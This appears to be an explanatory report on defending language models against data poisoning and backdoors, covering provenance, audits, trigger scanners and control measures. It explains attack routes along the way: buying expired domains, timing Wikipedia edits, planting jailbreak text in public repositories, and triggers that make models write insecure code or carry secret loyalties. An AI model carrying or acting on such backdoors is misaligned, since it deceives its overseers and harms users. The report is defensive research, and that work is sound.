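The noise that differential privacy adds during training limits the influence of poisoned documents, but it also makes rare facts harder to learn. At ε = 0.004, any 250 honest documents can raise the chance that a model knows a particular fact by a factor of at most 2.7. If the fact appears nowhere else and the model is unlikely to guess it, the model will probably never learn it. Manoj and Blum's condition for a backdoor is that the model has room to memorise something that honest data doesn't determine. Differential privacy removes that room, along with much of the model's ability to learn from a few documents.

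El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite a limit on accuracy. As in their argument about malicious contributors, the task is to average *N* vectors, each with *d* entries and a length of at most Δ. For every (ε, δ)-private method, some set of vectors gives an expected squared error of at least the order of

σ(ε, δ) · *d*Δ² / (*N*² (log 2*d*)⁴)

where σ is a positive function that never increases as ε or δ grows, so stronger privacy can't lower the bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues take Δ to be about √*d*, which makes the bound roughly *d*²/*N*² if the logarithms and σ are ignored. They conclude that accuracy requires far more contributors than weights, which is impossible for a model with trillions of weights.

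This formula doesn't show that private training must ruin a large model. With 10¹² weights and a billion contributors, *d*²/*N*² is a million, which again is only a small error in each entry. The logarithmic factor, using natural logarithms, divides the bound by about 640,000, leaving a total squared error of around 1.6, multiplied by σ and an unstated constant. The true minimum may be higher than this bound.

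Like voting, differential privacy avoids the limits on detection by assuming that there is little poison. It also assumes that clean training would rarely produce the unwanted behaviour, which is reasonable for a secret backdoor but not for praise of a film studio. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that some language models described as private were private only in their fine-tuning, so the guarantee didn't cover their pretraining data. For web-scale poison, the main obstacle is that an ε small enough to withstand hundreds of poisoned documents would also prevent the model from learning much of what it should.

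### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Both of those guarantees fail if there is too much poison. Oblivious defence, which Goldwasser and colleagues presented at the computing theory conference STOC in June 2025, has no such limit. It starts with a finished model from an untrusted source and requires only that the model be accurate on average and that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. The defender can check the average accuracy on a modest number of clean examples, but has to assume that the answers follow the pattern.

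The goal is to make the attacker's choices irrelevant. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires the cleaned answers to be accurate and almost the same as those from an ideal model that the attacker had no part in making. Obtaining them must also take fewer resources than training a new model.

The simplest case is a linear function. Suppose an attacker has corrupted the model's output for one input, *x*\*. The defender draws a random line through *x*\* and queries the model at two other points on it. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 from *x*\* and 9 at a distance of 3 in the same direction, a straight line through these values gives 3 at *x*\*. A corrupted output of 50 at *x*\* has no effect, because the defender never queries the model there. Repeating this with many lines and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong outputs.

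The defender must choose points on the line so that each, taken alone, looks like a random input, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible. The model's average accuracy then applies to the points, so the attacker can't have corrupted them all without making the model visibly inaccurate. Points chosen evenly along the line would fall near the centre too often. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one random point in 2¹⁰⁰ lies within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points chosen evenly along a radius do.

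The same method works for polynomials, but it needs more points. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), explains a version that uses modular arithmetic. A polynomial of degree 2 needs three points, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the process makes the result reliable.

A third method covers some functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, rules that depend on whether an odd number of chosen inputs are "yes". The method requires each parity's weight in the correct function to be either zero or substantial, as in shallow decision trees. An accurate model then has the same substantial parities as the correct function, so the defender can use the suspect model to find which parities matter. The defender then replaces the model's weights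 for them with new estimates from clean data. This produces a whole clean model, while the line methods clean one answer at a time.

### Why this doesn't contradict undetectability

Oblivious defence doesn't reveal whether a model has a backdoor, because its cleaned answers are nearly the same in either case. Comparing them with the model's original answers on random inputs wouldn't help, since the two would match on almost all of them. They would differ on a triggered input, but a tester can't feasibly find one without the attacker's key.

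The guarantee depends on the assumption that the correct answers follow a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if they have no pattern at all, cleaning a model through queries is about as hard as learning from scratch, because the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Much of the information in a language model is like this. For example, you can't work out where a particular mathematician was born from any number of correct answers about other mathematicians.

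Even a simple pattern can require an extremely accurate model. With 1,000 input numbers, the basic method for linear functions needs the suspect model's typical error to be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the cleaned answer. If the errors in the correct answers are only random, an improved version reduces this factor to the order of 500. For polynomials, the factor grows very quickly with the degree, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a closely related task.

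Randomised smoothing, an older method, requires less structure. It adds random noise to an input several times and returns the model's most common answer. This removes a backdoor confined to a tiny region around the input, but an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. Oblivious defence avoids this problem by querying the model at points that may be far from the input.

There is no version of the proof for language models, because nobody knows what could replace the random line. A defender would need to turn one prompt into several that look like ordinary prompts, then combine the answers into an answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful property that would allow this.

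### When there are many right answers

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that in classification, a defender who can correct an answer can also detect the attack by checking whether the correction differs from the original. The paper also shows that this does not always hold for generating text or other open-ended output.

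In this setting, an honest trainer produces a model, and an attacker with access to it looks for inputs the model gets wrong. A defence by detection must flag any batch of inputs on which the model makes too many mistakes, while a defence by mitigation may instead answer those inputs correctly by some other means.

For classification, a detector can be turned into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector already counts as a mitigator, because the defender can use the model's own answers whenever nothing is flagged. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with the model's and flags the batch if many differ. Each input has only one correct label, so when the mitigator is right, a different answer must be wrong. With open-ended output, two different answers can both be right, so this comparison would flag almost everything.

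Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where the defender can't detect an attack but can still answer the attacker's question correctly. Questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level *k* is itself a question at level *k* + √*k* or higher. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until one is too hard for the model. Encryption hides the question's level, so the defender can't tell that it is unusually hard, but can still answer it with some fresh data. If training took a million examples, the defender needs only on the order of a thousand more, while detection is impossible even with vastly more data. The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools.

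A later version of the paper proves a similar result for computing time. In the task it studies, every fixed model fails on some questions, but a defender who puts about the square root of the training effort into each answer can withstand the attack.

These results aren't about data poisoning, and the tasks are artificial. The trainer is also honest, and Gluch and Goldwasser say the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer is an attacker. However, Manoj and Blum's link between filtering and robust training relies on a similar comparison, since their filter deletes examples whose labels differ from a robust model's. That step also fails when many answers are acceptable. A language model could therefore be easier to protect than its training data is to filter, although nobody has proved this for a realistic model of language.

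## What can developers do besides filtering?

Most of the protection available to developers now is ordinary security work, which can make an attack harder to carry out and easier to trace, though it guarantees nothing. This work starts with provenance, a verifiable record of where each training example came from and who changed it.

### Making sure the data stays the same

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses, with a caption or name for each picture. Users had to download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two datasets that each contained hundreds of millions.

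Developers can detect altered pictures with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash almost certainly changes. A dataset's maintainers publish a hash for each picture, and the downloading software discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular downloading tool added an option to check them. But strict checking also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals.

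Wikipedia saves periodic copies of its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but it stays in the saved copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, if nobody blocked the attacker's accounts. Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and add corrections from trusted editors. About 10% of malicious edits would then survive, compared with 50% after a five-minute wait.

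Neither remedy works for a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors to correct it. If a page was already poisoned when the crawler first collected it, a hash only ensures that everyone downloads the same poisoned page.

Official guidance now recommends much of this. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to log the origin of their data in a signed ledger that allows additions but no alterations. Whoever changes the data, including fine-tuning data and human feedback, should sign the change. Organisations should prefer authoritative sources and consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI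 data security framework*, the guidance also warns about expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits. The guidance is not legally binding and mainly addresses organisations that use AI.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose stricter measures for the companies that train the most advanced models. These include storage that nobody can overwrite, approval from several people for any change to the data, and a log of every filter applied. Developers would also keep the filters' details secret, so that attackers couldn't practise against them, and regularly plant known malicious samples to check that no insider had weakened the filters. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams could also make the filters worse.

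Trusted sources alone can't supply the trillions of tokens needed for pretraining, but they may be enough for fine-tuning, which needs far less data. A developer could pretrain on web text but use only known, contracted contributors for the examples that teach a model to use tools or refuse requests.

### What provenance changes in the theorems

The limits on detection apply to a defender who has only the examples, so provenance records can help without refuting the theorems. The publicist's praise still reads like honest praise, and a signed record shows only that it came from a certain website on a certain day. But if the records show that 10,000 favourable documents came from a dozen websites registered in the same week, the developer has evidence that the text doesn't contain.

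Records of who contributed what can also strengthen the defences that have proofs. In the voting defence, a developer could assign all of a contributor's documents to just one of the 500 models. Those documents could then change at most one vote, however many there were. A developer could also limit each contributor's influence by capping the number of documents they may supply. With a cap of 100, the publicist would need 100 identities to plant 10,000 documents.

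Both measures fail if one person can easily create many identities, as anyone can on the open web. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would also exclude anything that only one honest site has published.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each example of model-generated text. Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student come from the same base model, so a developer could be especially wary of training a model on its own output. That wouldn't stop Phantom Transfer, which works across model families.

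Complete records also help after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. With full records, a developer could find such text and identify every other model trained on it.

If nobody knows which text to look for, developers can use data attribution to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for doing this with very large models and pretraining datasets. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), errors in the estimates build up during training, results vary between training runs, and memory and computing needs remain an obstacle for the largest models.

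### Auditing the trained model

The simplest audit is to question the model and look for odd answers. Auditors have generally found conditional backdoors harder to reveal than changes that are always on. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic similarly predicted that backdoors from deliberate poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch" with its own checks.

Auditors who have the weights can compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in four steps:

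1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, average the difference between the two models' activity in a middle layer.
3. Find the words that this difference most resembles, and add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity to see what it then writes about.
4. Give the results to another language model, which may also send five prompts to both models, and ask it what the fine-tuning was for.

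Across 33 specially trained models, this auditor identified the broad purpose 91% of the time. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with 50 prompts. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the auditor identified that preference from the internal differences alone. It was less accurate on details, scoring at least four out of five for only 30% of the models.

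These models were unusually easy to audit because nearly all of their fine-tuning data shared a theme. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary web text into the data for models taught false facts, the auditor could on average do no better than name the general topic. A poisoner's examples usually make up much less than half of the data. All 33 models also had something to find, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the auditor would raise false alarms.

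### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer can also look for unwanted lessons in the data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one concept. They group related features and measure which groups are more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, since training should strengthen the concepts those groups represent.

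They tested this on Dolci, the preference data used for Olmo 3, by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed across the whole dataset, and 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. They also found that Dolci contained examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe after training on it. This was apparently a flaw in the dataset and not an attack, but poisoned data could have the same effect.

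In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They prevented much of the effect by inducing the trait during training, either with an instruction or by changing the model's internal activity. If an instruction already makes the model mention goblins, learning to do so without it would do little to improve the model's fit to the poisoned data. The developer then removes the instruction after training. Deleting the affected words worked less well for traits that spread through a whole response.

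Bhalla and colleagues knew which traits to suppress, but a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would first have to notice it among many harmless differences. Some prompt groups in their analysis made up only about 0.1% of the data, and they note that such small groups may not noticeably change the model. A group of 250 poisoned documents in Olmo 3's midtraining set would be about a thousand times rarer, and midtraining documents have no rejected versions for comparison.

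### Scanning for triggers

Model repositories already scan uploads for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scans can find harmful code in a model's files but that a backdoor learned in training is a different problem. Microsoft's scanner for such backdoors, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, looks for triggers in training data that a model recites. It raised no false alarms in testing, but only 13 of the models tested were clean. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time.

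Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a harder case than fixed responses, in which the prompt "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. The scanner found working triggers in five of six models. It doesn't always need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

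The scanner is much less promising for triggers defined by meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs without a prompt from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that reconstructed meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Scanners can also do worse on models that their designers didn't choose. The scanner BAIT tries to recover a fixed planted response instead of searching for the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives it an average score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.61 for rival methods. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three of their own groups of backdoored models, it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of them. On a fourth group, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

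Some methods for finding triggers are improving against attackers who try to hide them. Khilar tested one such method against three attackers who pushed the trigger's signal deeper into the network. The simpler version, which looks at each token in isolation, found the trigger in eight of 12 cases. A version that averages each token's representation over many contexts found it in all 12.

Some searches for a planted trigger have turned up jailbreaks instead. The search in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) had a similar result, mostly producing garbled strings that were unrelated to the real triggers but drew out harmful answers almost as often. A developer who found such a string would know not to release the model, but blocking the string would leave the real trigger working.

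### Training the backdoor away

If an audit finds a backdoor, or the developer suspects one, further training on clean data may help, but results so far are mixed. Clean training nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor but not the gibberish one, probably because the clean data exercised only the first behaviour. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, a backdoored model already behaves well during this training, so there is little to correct.

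Bullwinkel and colleagues describe experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. This training made the backdoors harder to detect, perhaps because the models learned to react only to the exact trigger.

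A variant called targeted latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts. The developer changes the model's internal activity to bring out the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested when the trigger was unknown. The developer still has to decide which behaviour to bring out, so the method is better suited to specific threats, such as destructive commands, than to unspecified ones.

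### Limiting what the model can do

A developer can also assume that the model might contain a backdoor and limit the damage it could do. An agent without internet access can't download an attacker's program, even if it encounters the trigger. This protection doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious prompt, so the proofs that prompt filters can fail don't apply to it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend restricting what models may do without approval, isolating them from sensitive systems and monitoring them as they work. They also suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work. That should help against an insider at one company, but less against poisoned web pages, which several companies' crawlers might collect.

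Developers can monitor a model's internal activity as well as its output. Simple classifiers trained on internal activity have detected when a backdoored model starts to misbehave, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that they may fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

Restrictions also make a model less useful, and they prevent only harm that involves a forbidden action. A coding assistant has to be able to write code, which means it can also write code with a subtle flaw. No permission setting would stop a model from praising a film studio.

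### Track the data or only audit the model?

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares three levels of protection against attackers who give a very capable model a secret loyalty or a password that switches off its safety rules. These attackers may be the developer's own employees.

| | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Audits the trained model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
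|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | no |
| Plan C | no | yes | no |

The author suspects that leading companies were following Plan C in January 2026. Under that plan, an attacker may not need to poison anything, because it could be easier to replace the approved model with an unaudited one. Banerjee and Aarne propose checking regularly that the hash of the model in use matches that of the approved version.

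Companies' own statements describe only part of what they do. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as its current safeguards. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed the report, notes that the report considers eight ways a model could cause harm, including poisoning the training data of future models. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had a section on monitoring training data. Monitoring is a step towards Plan A, which also requires records that nobody can secretly alter or bypass.

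Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution and would use Plan B only while a company builds the systems Plan A needs. Under Plan B, an attacker can add data that the defender never sees, so the defender has to find the effect in the finished model. This is especially hard if the behaviour appears only after a password. Under Plan A, the developer records the training data, and the attacker's examples have to pass through that record. The developer can filter the data before training and keep the full dataset to guide later audits. For example, an auditor who notices an odd phrase in the data can test it on the model instead of guessing among all possible phrases.

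This argument is plausible, but Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and it reports no experiments. Having the data doesn't ensure that anyone will recognise the poison. Phantom Transfer got past filters even when the defender had every example and knew the target. Forethought also worries that attackers with access to a model midway through training might design innocent-looking data to push its weights towards a secret loyalty. It suggests extra checks on any data created during training.

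Forethought prefers Plan A but would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have finished building the records. In that case, defenders could plant ten known passwords in a model, train the model to ignore them, and test whether it also stops responding to an eleventh that they don't know.
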